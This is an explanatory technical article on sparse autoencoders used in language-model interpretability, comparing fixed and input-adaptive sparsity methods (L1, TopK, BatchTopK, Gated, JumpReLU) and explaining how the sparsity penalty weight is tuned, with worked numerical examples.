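# Fixed and input-adaptive sparsity in sparse autoencoders, and the cost of tuning the sparsity penalty

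## What a sparse autoencoder does, and what its sparsity setting controls

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model. They use it in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. The autoencoder rewrites each activation, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a much longer learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person can name. If so, the few directions active on a given word describe what the larger network represents there.

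*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) independently applied sparse autoencoders to language models. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025), Anthropic and OpenAI scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in 2024, and other groups then trained sparse autoencoders on the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

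Anyone training a sparse autoencoder has to decide how many directions may be active at once. Some training methods take that number as a setting, while others penalize activity and let training determine the number. A separate question is whether every input gets the same number or some inputs get more than others, and papers in the field often confuse the two questions.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

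A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector of activations for each token. In some layers, the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of that vector separately, and researchers call these coordinates neurons. The obvious way to interpret a network is to find the inputs that activate each neuron.

This sometimes works. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point to neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond almost only to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Bricken and colleagues trained a very small language model, with one layer and 512 neurons in the part they examined, and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and knowing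 only that it is active tells us very little about the input.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, spread across many neurons. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, an active feature makes several others look slightly active too, which is called interference. If every feature is rare, two that interfere seldom occur together, and the network's nonlinear functions can filter out much of the small noise that remains.

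Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network trained to store five features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

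How far this carries over to large models is less certain, and Elhage and colleagues themselves call it "very unclear". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so they don't prove it. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a model has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature, but about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

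A sparse autoencoder relies on a slightly different premise, that activations are roughly sums of a few directions. Barez and colleagues treat this premise as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list representations it describes poorly.

### From an activation to a short sum

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the token "Canada" as an example. Its activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A sparse autoencoder takes this sum as input and has to recover the individual directions without a list of which ones exist.

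Let x be the activation vector, with n numbers. The autoencoder has m hidden units, called latents, and m is normally much larger than n. (Bricken and colleagues trained versions with between 512 and 131,072 latents for their 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 most closely.) The encoder computes a score for every latent, and an activation function σ turns the scores into latent values z:

a = W(x − b) + c

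z = σ(a)

Here W is a learned matrix with one row per latent, and b and c are learned offsets. In the original design σ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. Most of the methods that compete with that design differ from it chiefly in σ. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that are left:

x̂ = b + Dz = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The columns d₁ to dₘ of the matrix D are the learned directions, which together make up the dictionary. Suppose there are five latents and the encoder's scores are 3.0, −0.4, −2.1, 1.5 and −0.2. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, giving z = (3.0, 0, 0, 1.5, 0). The reconstruction is b + 3.0d₁ + 1.5d₄, which uses only two of the five directions.

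Many papers call a latent a "feature". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep "feature" for the concept that the larger network represents, so a given latent may or may not capture a feature. One latent in the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues closely matches a concept, Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its value exceeds 5. No single neuron matches Arabic script this well; the one whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues say they picked examples that are easy to check, so this one shows that clean latents exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

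Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make a loss small, on average, over a large stock of activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, write the common objective in a general form:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Ω(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The sparsity term Ω(z) grows as the latents become more active, and λ is the penalty weight. Without a constraint on sparsity, an autoencoder with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct its input by using many latents together, and nothing would push it to represent concepts separately. Some methods drop the sparsity term and use σ to limit latent activity instead.

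### Counting the active latents

The natural measure of sparsity is L0, the number of nonzero latents, which is 2 in the example above. Since this number may differ between inputs, papers usually report the average L0 over many tokens, and often call that "L0" too.

L0 would also be the natural choice for Ω, but gradient descent can't use it directly. A small change to the weights almost always leaves the number of active latents the same, so the derivative of L0 is zero nearly everywhere and gives training no direction to follow. The original design therefore uses the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values (4.5 in the example), which has a nonzero slope wherever a latent is active. However, L1 penalizes a latent's size as well as its presence, which leads to the systematic underestimates known as shrinkage.

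The L1 penalty can also be lowered without making the latents any sparser. If every latent value is halved and every column of D is doubled in length, the reconstruction stays the same and the penalty drops by half, so the loss improves even though the same latents are active. People who train sparse autoencoders usually prevent this by fixing the length of every column of D at one.

With an L1 penalty, the weight λ controls the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. According to Shu and colleagues, a higher λ pushes more latents to zero and loses information, while a lower λ improves reconstruction but leaves more latents active, which makes the result harder to interpret. The value of λ doesn't show in advance how many latents will be active, so a trainer who wants an average L0 of 50 has to run the training and count the active latents.

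The L1 penalty comes from sparse coding. In the 1990s researchers decomposed natural images into a few basic elements each and found that the elements resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex, while engineers applied the same idea to other signals. The problem is to find the fewest directions from a known dictionary whose weighted sum gives a known signal. It is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the dictionary grows. Trying every set of 50 directions out of 4,096 would mean going through about 10¹¹⁶ sets. Classical methods approximate the answer, either by greedily picking one direction at a time or by replacing the count of directions with the L1 sum, which is far easier to minimise. Both shortcuts provably find the exact answer if the directions are sufficiently unlike one another, but Barez and colleagues think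 that the directions in a language model probably overlap too much for such guarantees. A sparse autoencoder approximates more roughly, because it replaces the search for each new signal with one pass through a fixed encoder and has to learn the dictionary at the same time. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods but chose the autoencoder, partly because it could handle 8 billion activations. They also worried that a stronger search might find features that the language model cannot use, since the model also makes only a single pass through each layer. Every sparsity setting therefore adjusts an approximate solution, and none guarantees the smallest set of directions.

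### Measuring what sparsity costs

Raw squared error is hard to compare between models, because some models have larger activations than others. Explained variance removes the scale:

explained variance = 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

If the fraction of variance explained is 0.9, the reconstruction misses a tenth of the variation in the activations. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) defines the "fraction of variance explained" as Var(x − x̂)/Var(x), but that ratio is the *unexplained* share, which is zero for a perfect reconstruction.

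Using more latents nearly always improves reconstruction, so a measure of reconstruction means little without the number of latents used. Researchers run a sweep, training a set of autoencoders that differ only in the sparsity setting. They plot each autoencoder's reconstruction error against its average L0, the average number of latents it uses, to get the sparsity–reconstruction curve. When two methods are on the same plot, the method with the lower curve reconstructs better with the same average number of latents.

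The curve has become the standard way to compare methods, but it can't show whether the latents correspond to anything. Bricken and colleagues looked for one easily measured number that would track interpretability and didn't find a satisfactory one. They tried the total information in the autoencoder and its data, but a run with hundreds of latents active per token could score better than a much sparser one. They ended up relying on several signals, including reading latents by hand. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and dispute the assumption, common among users of the curve, that any sufficiently low L0 is as legitimate as any other.

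### Three meanings of "fixed"

Papers that compare sparsity methods often contrast "fixed" sparsity with "adaptive" sparsity. The word "fixed" covers at least three arrangements.

A trainer can fix the penalty weight λ, which is then the same for every input. Training determines both the average L0 and the number of active latents on each input. Alternatively, the trainer can fix the average number and let it vary between inputs. With an average of 50 over four tokens, the counts might be 20, 35, 60 and 85. The strictest option is to fix the number on every input, so that each of the four tokens gets 50 latents, whether the text is a legal argument or a row of dashes.

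| Method | What the trainer sets | Where the average L0 comes from | Does the count vary between inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Penalty weight λ | Training; the trainer measures it afterwards | Yes |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | Penalty weight λ, plus some training details | Training; the trainer measures it afterwards | Yes |
| TopK | The count k | The trainer, directly | No |
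| BatchTopK | The average count k | The trainer, directly, over each training batch | Yes |
| Predicted k (AdaptiveK) | A range for k and a rule that maps predictions into it | The predictions for the inputs at hand | Yes |

In TopK, k is the maximum number of latents an input can activate. Yao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The sampled inputs activated exactly k latents for settings from 20 to 320, but often fewer than k at k = 640. Their version applies ReLU before selecting the top k, so an input with fewer than 640 positive scores activates fewer than 640 latents.

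BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per input (L0), so the setting need not be a whole number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one autoencoder at an L0 of 1.8. BatchTopK guarantees this average only on training batches. After training, a single threshold replaces the batch-wide selection so that the result for one input doesn't depend on the others in its batch. The average can then change on text unlike the training data.

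When k is predicted, the trainer still makes choices that affect sparsity. Yao and colleagues set the range of k, from 20 to 320, and keep a small L1 term in the loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note in a footnote that, with every method, the trainer has to decide what average L0 to aim for. TopK and BatchTopK take the number directly, while L1 and JumpReLU methods reach it through a coefficient in the loss.

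Barez and colleagues sort the methods differently, labeling the sparsity of L1 methods "soft", that of JumpReLU "learned", and that of both TopK and BatchTopK "hard". These labels describe how the constraint enters the training, which is useful to know when tuning. TopK and BatchTopK belong together in that respect because each needs only a value of k. But the label "hard" also groups TopK, the only method in the table with a constant count, with BatchTopK, whose count varies freely within the batch.

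The confusion is most harmful in arguments for newer methods. Yao and colleagues justify their method by saying that existing autoencoders impose "uniform sparsity constraints" however complex the input is, so simple inputs get too many latents and complex ones too few. They make this criticism of TopK and BatchTopK as well as methods that rely on a penalty.

The criticism that sparse autoencoders use a fixed number of latents for every input is fair for TopK, but not for methods that use a sparsity penalty. Those methods apply the same penalty coefficient, λ, to every input, but the number of active latents varies. An L1 penalty adds λv to the loss when a latent is active with value v, so activating the latent lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λv. Some activations have many latents that meet this condition, and others have only a few. After training,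 λ is no longer used, and the number of active latents on a new token is the number with positive scores. The ReLU autoencoders of 2023 were therefore already input-adaptive. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents across a batch, but the number can vary between inputs.

A method that predicts k for each input may allocate latents across inputs better than a uniform penalty or threshold does, but this needs to be tested. If it beats an L1 or BatchTopK autoencoder at the same average L0, varying the number of active latents per input can't be the whole explanation, because L1 and BatchTopK autoencoders vary it too.

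## Choosing the weight of an L1 penalty

The simplest possible case shows what the weight λ of an L1 penalty does. Take an activation that contains a single feature, x = c·d, where d is a direction of length one and c is the feature's true coefficient. (In this section, c no longer stands for the encoder's offset.) Suppose the dictionary already has a latent with exactly this direction, so that training only has to settle the latent's value a. The squared error is (c − a)², and the loss is

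L(a) = (c − a)² + λa, with a ≥ 0

The slope of this loss is −2(c − a) + λ, which is zero at a = c − λ/2. If c is smaller than λ/2, that point is negative and ReLU rules it out. The loss then rises all the way from a = 0, so the best value is zero. Both cases fit in one line:

a = max(0, c − λ/2)

Statisticians call this rule a soft threshold. With λ = 1, a feature with coefficient 3 gets a latent value of 2.5, and a feature with coefficient 0.4 gets 0. For the strong feature, the true value of 3 would give a loss of 3, all from the penalty, while 2.5 gives a loss of 2.75, with 2.5 from the penalty and 0.25 from the error. For the weak feature, a latent value of 0 gives a loss of 0.16, all from the error, while the true value would give a loss of 0.4, all from the penalty.

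So the penalty sets coefficients below λ/2 to zero and reduces all others by λ/2, which is the shrinkage mentioned earlier. Because the reduction is the same for every active latent, weak features lose the largest share of their value. With λ = 1, a coefficient of 10 loses 5% of its value, and a coefficient of 0.6 loses more than 80%. Raising λ to remove noise also increases the error on everything above the noise.

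The formula is exact only for directions at right angles. If two active latents have directions with cosine similarity ρ, each loses λ/(2(1 + ρ)). For λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, that is a third instead of a half. A real encoder also computes all its values in one pass and can't find the best value for each input.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same constant loss and checked for it in real autoencoders. For each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, they trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. They then continued training without the penalty, allowing each latent's scale to change, and measured how much each one grew.

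According to the formula, every latent should grow by the same amount. In the layer studied most closely, growth had almost no correlation with a latent's strength (−0.08), which is consistent with the formula, but the correlation rose to 0.38 after controlling for how often the latent was active. Growth also had a correlation of 0.57 with this frequency, which the formula does not include. The single-latent case therefore explains only part of the shrinkage in a real autoencoder.

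### Why a value of λ does not carry over

Multiply every activation by 10. The coefficients 3 and 0.4 become 30 and 4, the cut-off for λ = 1 is still 0.5, and both latents now survive. To get the old selection back, the trainer has to raise λ to 10. The same holds for a whole autoencoder. If the activations grow by a factor s, and the latents and the decoder's offset grow with them, the loss becomes

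‖sx − sx̂‖² + λ′·s·Σz = s²·(‖x − x̂‖² + (λ′/s)·Σz)

This is the original loss times a constant if λ′ = sλ. Any other choice of λ′ changes which latents are active.

In practice s can be large. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that raw activations vary in size by several orders of magnitude between layers and between sites within a layer. *Gemma Scope* divides the activations by a fixed constant so that their mean squared length is one, which lets a value of λ transfer more reliably between layers and sites.

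The appropriate weight also depends on whether the code sums or averages the squared error. Wright and Sharkey average it over the 512 coordinates of the activation, so their weight of 0.002 is equivalent to a λ of about 1.02 in the formulas used here, which sum it. With that weight, the average L0 was 13 in the first layer and 81 in the last.

Normalising the inputs removes the factor s, but the same λ can still affect two sets of activations differently even if their average lengths are equal. For example, an activation of length 5 may contain one feature with coefficient 5, or 25 features at right angles to each other, each with coefficient 1. With λ = 1, the first case gives one active latent and the second gives 25. With λ = 2.5, the first case still gives one active latent, but the second gives none.

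Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) contain a small experiment in which this can be seen. The researchers scaled each dataset so that the average length of an activation was √n, with the stated aim that λ should mean the same thing for models of different sizes. They then trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on two small language models, on the residual stream and on the outputs of MLPs, the parts of a layer that contain the neurons. The average L0 came out as follows:

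| Activations | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| Four-layer model, MLP of layer 2 | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream at layer 2 | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 |

At λ = 5, the value Anthropic recommends as a default, the counts still differ by a factor of two. The effect of changing λ also varies, since doubling it from 5 to 10 roughly halves the count in the first row but cuts it almost to a quarter in the third.

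The width of the dictionary also affects how many latents are active (L0) at a given λ. Suppose that two orthogonal features often occur together, with coefficients 3 and 4. Two separate latents have an L1 sum of 7. A dictionary with spare latents can give the combination its own latent, with coefficient √(3² + 4²) = 5. The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty is lower and L0 drops from two to one without any change in λ. Anthropic's researchers also mention cases in actual training where halving the number of latents and doubling the training time changed the error and the L1 sum by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%.

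All of this assumes that decoder vectors have length one. This constraint is usually imposed because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. If a latent has value a and its decoder vector has length r, it contributes ra to the reconstruction, and minimising (c − ra)² + λa gives a contribution of c − λ/(2r). With r = 10, a penalty weight of 1 therefore has the same effect as a weight of 0.1 with r = 1.

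Anthropic's 2024 setup lets the lengths vary and multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder vector inside the penalty:

λ·(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … + zₘ‖dₘ‖)

The penalty on a contribution of ra is now λra whatever r is, so making the vectors longer doesn't reduce it. After training, the researchers rescale the weights so that every direction has length one again, which leaves the outputs unchanged. They believe this was the most important change to their method since 2023, but they hadn't tested every change separately. They also judged the changes by training loss, which they concede isn't what they ultimately care about.

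### A fifty-fold gap between two sets of weights

The range of penalty weights used can differ greatly between models, as in the comparison of methods by Yao and colleagues. For three kinds of penalty-trained autoencoder (the original ReLU design, Anthropic's refined version, and the Gated design described below), they used six weights from 0.6 to 4 on the two Pythia models and six from 0.012 to 0.06 on the larger Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Phi models. Paired from smallest to largest, the Pythia weights are 50 to 75 times as large. For TopK and BatchTopK, they used the same settings on every model, from 20 to 640.

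The plotted reconstruction errors are around ten or below for Pythia-70M and near a hundred for Gemma-2-2B, although the two sets of autoencoders miss broadly similar shares of the variance. Gemma's raw activations must therefore vary on a larger scale, and by the rule λ′ = sλ they would call for a larger weight. This counts against the conclusion that larger models need weaker penalties.

A difference in normalisation could explain the gap. Yao and colleagues trained their baselines with the *dictionary_learning* library by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller, which scales inputs to a mean squared length of one only if the user turns that option on. If they turned it on for the larger models but not for Pythia, and if Pythia's raw activations are much longer than one, the rule predicts weights of this kind. But the paper doesn't describe how they normalised the baselines' inputs, so this is a guess.

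The weights for the larger models may also have been copied from earlier work. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether repeated training runs find the same features, lists the same six values for ReLU autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also lists them, for two Gemma models and a Qwen model. This looks more like a shared default than a separate search on each model. The gap is therefore good evidence that a weight copied from one setup can be wrong by a factor of 50 in another, but we can't infer much from it about which weights suit large models.

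### Setting λ in practice

The usual procedure starts by scaling the activations by a single constant. The constant has to be reported with λ because two conventions are in use. One gives the activations an average length of √n, where n is the number of coordinates, and the other gives them a mean squared length of one. Activations are therefore about √n times as long under the first convention. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so the factor is 48, and Anthropic's default λ of 5, which uses the first convention, corresponds to roughly 0.1 under the second. After training, the trainer can fold the constant into the autoencoder's weights so that the autoencoder accepts raw activations.

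Anthropic's researchers raise λ linearly from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training steps. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses a warm-up of 5,000 steps, about 2% of each training run. The warm-up is probably needed because the decoder directions are close to random at the start, so most latents reduce the error very little, and a full penalty would push many of their pre-activations below zero on every input. ReLU passes no gradient to a latent that is never active, so these latents might never recover.

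A warm-up also has to fit the length of the run. Yao and colleagues trained on 250,000 activations, which is only 122 steps at their batch size of 2,048. With a 5,000-step warm-up, λ would have reached 2.4% of its nominal value by the end of training. They give no warm-up schedule for their baselines, which is another reason to be careful with the weights they list.

The training loss can't be used to choose the weight λ, because the loss includes λ and would usually be lowest with λ set to zero. Anthropic's researchers say they pick the weight that yields the most useful features for later analysis, which is sensible but slow. Most trainers instead aim for a target average L0. *SAEBench* targets six L0 values between 20 and 640 and warns that its penalty-trained autoencoders may not hit them exactly.

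Runs at two penalty weights allow a reasonable guess at L0 for a third. If L0 falls in a straight line against λ on log-log axes, the λ = 5 values in Anthropic's table can be estimated from the λ = 2 and λ = 10 columns. For the two MLP rows, the estimates are 40 and 71, close to the measured 38.7 and 69.9. For the residual stream, the estimate is 23 and the measured value is 33. Interpolation will often save a run or two, but the trainer still has to count the active latents at the end.

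Dead latents also need monitoring, but definitions of them vary widely. Anthropic's researchers call a latent dead if it hasn't activated on 10 million samples, and fewer than 1% of theirs were dead at the end of training. Marks and colleagues report the share of latents that activate at least once on 8,192 random tokens. A latent that activates on one token in 100,000 is alive by Anthropic's definition but probably won't activate in a sample of 8,192 tokens.

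A high number of dead latents suggests that λ is too large or rose too quickly, but it isn't proof. In Wright and Sharkey's experiment, which used the same penalty weight throughout, the third layer had 422 dead latents and an average L0 of 46, while the first had only 101 dead latents and an average L0 of 13. Initialisation also plays a part, and *SAEBench* reports that it was important to start the decoder as the transpose of the encoder.

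Better signs that the weight is too large are reconstructions much shorter than the originals and weak features with no latent. Another is absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its direction. For instance, a latent for "starts with C" may stay silent on "Canada" because the latent for "Canada" already includes that information. This lowers the penalty because one latent fires instead of two. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reproduces the effect in artificial data with known features. Absorption appears there when features occur together. If they occur together only most of the time, whether it still appears depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

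If the weight is too small, hundreds of latents are active on each token, and some activate on a large share of the text without any pattern that a person can name. The reconstruction error is very low, so it can't be used to detect this problem.

### Repairs that keep the weight

Wright and Sharkey corrected for shrinkage after training. They froze the encoder, which kept exactly the same latents active, and gave each latent a scaling factor. They then trained the scaling factors and the decoder without the penalty. Statisticians similarly use the lasso, a regression method with an L1 penalty, to choose variables and then refit the chosen ones without the penalty.

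The correction reduced squared error by about 9% on average. Replacing the language model's original activations with the reconstructions makes its predictions worse, and Wright and Sharkey found that the correction reversed 24% of the resulting increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Training only the scaling factors, with the decoder frozen too, reduced squared error by 6% and reversed 16% of the perplexity increase. When they also trained the encoder, many more latents became active, so the penalty was still needed to select latents. The correction can't restore a feature that the penalty has already removed. The 9% gain suggests that most of the error in these autoencoders was not shrinkage that rescaling can undo.

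Anthropic's April 2024 setup solved the decoder-length problem and made λ easier to transfer, but Anthropic still listed shrinkage as something to improve.

The Gated autoencoder deals with shrinkage during training. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder's work in two. One set of scores, the gate, decides which latents are active, and another set estimates their values. The preprint, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), gives the reasoning: the L1 penalty is necessary for choosing latents and only does harm when it touches their sizes. So the penalty applies to the gate alone. The loss has three terms, which *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) sets out in full:

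‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ ReLU(gate scores) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error of x̂. It trains the value estimates but can't train the gate, because the gate is either open or shut and its slope is zero nearly everywhere. The penalty alone would close the gate for every latent. The third term prevents this by measuring how well the positive gate scores alone reconstruct the activation, which favors keeping a gate open when it detects something useful. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate scores don't distort the dictionary.

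In the single-latent case, the gate score still settles at c − λ/2, so the gate opens only if c exceeds λ/2. But the value estimate can reach c, so the penalty no longer shrinks coefficients that pass the gate. With λ = 1, a coefficient of 3 stays 3, and a coefficient of 0.4 still becomes 0.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues report a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than earlier methods. Anthropic repeated the comparison in a later update and found that Gated and TopK autoencoders performed about equally well, and significantly better than L1-penalised autoencoders. The Gated design still needs its own search for λ. *Position* and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* both try weights up to 0.08 for Gated autoencoders and up to 0.06 for ReLU ones, while Yao and colleagues use the ReLU weights for both.

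P-annealing, which Yao and colleagues credit to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, changes the penalty but not the encoder. The sparsity term becomes λ·Σ|zᵢ|ᵖ, where p starts at 1, which is the L1 penalty, and moves towards 0 during training. As p approaches 0, every active latent adds nearly the same amount to the penalty whatever its value, so the term approximates a count of active latents. Large values therefore shrink less than under L1. With λ = 1 and p = 0.5, a coefficient of 3 becomes about 2.85, compared with 2.5 under the L1 penalty. Lowering p gradually is a compromise, because a penalty that only counts active latents provides no useful gradient for training.

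The weight λ also becomes harder to interpret, because the same λ penalizes a given latent value differently at each stage of training. As p falls from 1 to 0.5, the penalty on a latent with value 4 falls from 4λ to 2λ, while the penalty on a latent with value 0.04 rises from 0.04λ to 0.2λ. A weight that suits the L1 penalty may therefore not suit p-annealing, and Yao and colleagues list lower weights for p-annealing of 0.3 to 2 on Pythia and 0.006 to 0.025 on the larger models.

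## Learning a threshold for each latent

Gated autoencoders and p-annealing both start from an L1 penalty and then limit the damage it does to latent values. The JumpReLU autoencoder, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), drops L1 and penalises L0 directly. To do this, it gives every latent a threshold of its own. If u is the encoder's score for a latent and θ is the latent's threshold, a positive number that training adjusts, the latent's value is

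JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, otherwise 0

The threshold removes small activations caused by interference between features. Suppose a latent scores 3.0 on tokens that contain its feature and 0.3 on some tokens that don't, because those tokens contain other features whose directions overlap with its own. ReLU keeps both scores. Lowering the latent's offset by 0.5 would remove the 0.3, but it would also reduce the 3.0 to 2.5. A threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and leaves the 3.0 unchanged.

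The thresholds are the same for every input, but the number of active latents varies, as it does with ReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a Gated autoencoder whose gate and value estimates share weights computes the same function as JumpReLU. The two designs then differ only in their training loss.

### One latent under a penalty on the count

Take again an activation with a single feature, x = c·d, and a latent that already has the direction d. An L1 penalty adds λa to the loss when the latent has value a. A penalty on the count adds λ whenever the latent is active, whatever its value:

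L(a) = (c − a)² + λ if a > 0

L(0) = c²

Since the size of an active latent no longer affects the penalty, its best value is a = c, which gives a loss of λ. Switching the latent off gives a loss of c². The latent should therefore stay on, at its full value, when

c² > λ

and be zero otherwise. Statisticians call this rule a hard threshold. With λ = 1, a coefficient of 3 stays 3, where the L1 penalty reduced it to 2.5, so shrinkage disappears. But the cut-off has moved. L1 with λ = 1 keeps coefficients above 0.5, and the count penalty with λ = 1 keeps only those above 1. A weight from an L1 run is therefore no guide to the weight here, even on the same activations.

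The new weight, λ, is also more sensitive to scale. If all activations grow by a factor of s, the squared error grows by s² while the count of active latents stays the same, so the trainer has to multiply λ by s² to keep the same latents active. Under L1 the factor was only s. The two common ways of normalising Gemma-2-2B's activations give vectors whose lengths differ by a factor of 48, so the equivalent values of λ differ by a factor of 2,304.

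Penalising the number of active latents removes the incentive to shrink activations and lengthen decoder vectors to compensate, because rescaling a latent doesn't change whether it is active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues still fixed the decoder vectors' lengths at one in their JumpReLU runs, but later found that lifting this constraint didn't change the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Absorption and the merging of features that often occur together can still lower the penalty.

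### Why the threshold has no gradient

For a single token, the count of active latents has a slope of zero with respect to the threshold θ nearly everywhere. So does the reconstruction error, because θ affects it only through the jump in JumpReLU. If a latent scores 1.2 and θ is 0.5, raising θ changes neither term of the loss until it passes 1.2, when the latent switches off and the loss jumps. Gradient descent therefore can't use the loss on a single token to adjust θ.

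The average loss over many tokens is smooth. Among a million tokens, some will have scores between 0.5 and 0.6, and raising the threshold across that range switches the latent off on those tokens and no others. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of the average loss:

slope = (average of I at u = θ, minus λ) × p(θ), where I = 2θ·d·(x − x̂)

Here p(θ) is the density of scores at the threshold, which determines how many tokens a small change in θ affects. For a token exactly at the threshold, switching the latent off raises the squared error by I and lowers the penalty by λ. The formula treats a latent exactly at its threshold as half active in x̂. In the one-latent case I equals θ², so the slope is zero at θ = √λ, which agrees with the rule c² > λ.

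Interference raises the threshold. On a token without the feature, an active latent adds something the reconstruction doesn't need, so switching it off *reduces* the error by θ². If three quarters of the tokens at the threshold contain the feature and one quarter don't, the average of I is θ²/2. With λ = 1, the threshold would settle at about 1.41 instead of 1. The main argument for giving each latent its own threshold is that latents differ in how much interference they get.

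### The straight-through estimator and its bandwidth

Training has only a batch of tokens from which to estimate this slope, and hardly any score will lie exactly at a threshold. The solution is to use the scores in a narrow window around it. The width of the window is the bandwidth, ε. A training step then goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes the scores, and JumpReLU applies the thresholds exactly.
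2. For each latent, the program finds the tokens whose score lies within ε/2 of the threshold.
3. It computes I − λ for each of these tokens.
4. It adds up the results, divides by Nε, where N is the number of tokens in the batch, and moves the threshold in the opposite direction to the estimated slope.

Suppose that in a batch of 1,000 tokens, with θ = 0.5, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, eight scores fall between 0.45 and 0.55, and that switching the latent off would raise the error by 0.25 on each of those eight tokens. The estimated slope is 8 × (0.25 − 1) / (1,000 × 0.1) = −0.06, which is negative, so the threshold rises.

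This takes only a few lines of code. The true derivatives with respect to θ are zero, so the code uses substitute derivatives, which inside the window are −1/ε for the count and −θ/ε for JumpReLU. This substitution is called a straight-through estimator. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that averaging the substitute derivatives over a batch gives exactly the estimate in the four steps above, which statisticians call a kernel density estimate.

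The count penalty sends no gradient to the encoder or the decoder, which learn only to reconstruct. The thresholds alone make the autoencoder sparse.

The trainer must also choose the bandwidth, ε. A wide window biases the estimate by including tokens far from the threshold, while a narrow one makes it noisy by including few tokens. *Gemma Scope* reports that if ε is too large, the autoencoders are sparse but reconstruct less well than they could. If it is too small, the thresholds fail to train and the autoencoders never become sparse. Both papers use 0.001 for activations with a mean squared length of one. If the activations grow with s, ε must grow with it too, as the thresholds do. The shape of the window matters much less, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues got similar curves from several standard kernels.

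A bandwidth of 0.001 provides very little training signal for a rare latent's threshold. Suppose a latent has a positive score on one token in 1,000, and these scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. A batch of 4,096 tokens contains about four positive scores, and the window covers 1% of their range. On average, a score falls in the window once every 24 batches.

Both papers start the threshold at 0.001. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the logarithm of θ so that the threshold stays positive. They also set negative scores to zero before applying JumpReLU, because a window around a very low threshold could otherwise extend below zero and include negative scores.

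### The 2024 comparison and later experience

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with Gated and TopK autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31, using 8 billion tokens per run. They swept λ for JumpReLU and Gated, and k for TopK. They scored each autoencoder by how much its reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss. At the same average L0, JumpReLU consistently beat Gated and matched or slightly beat TopK.

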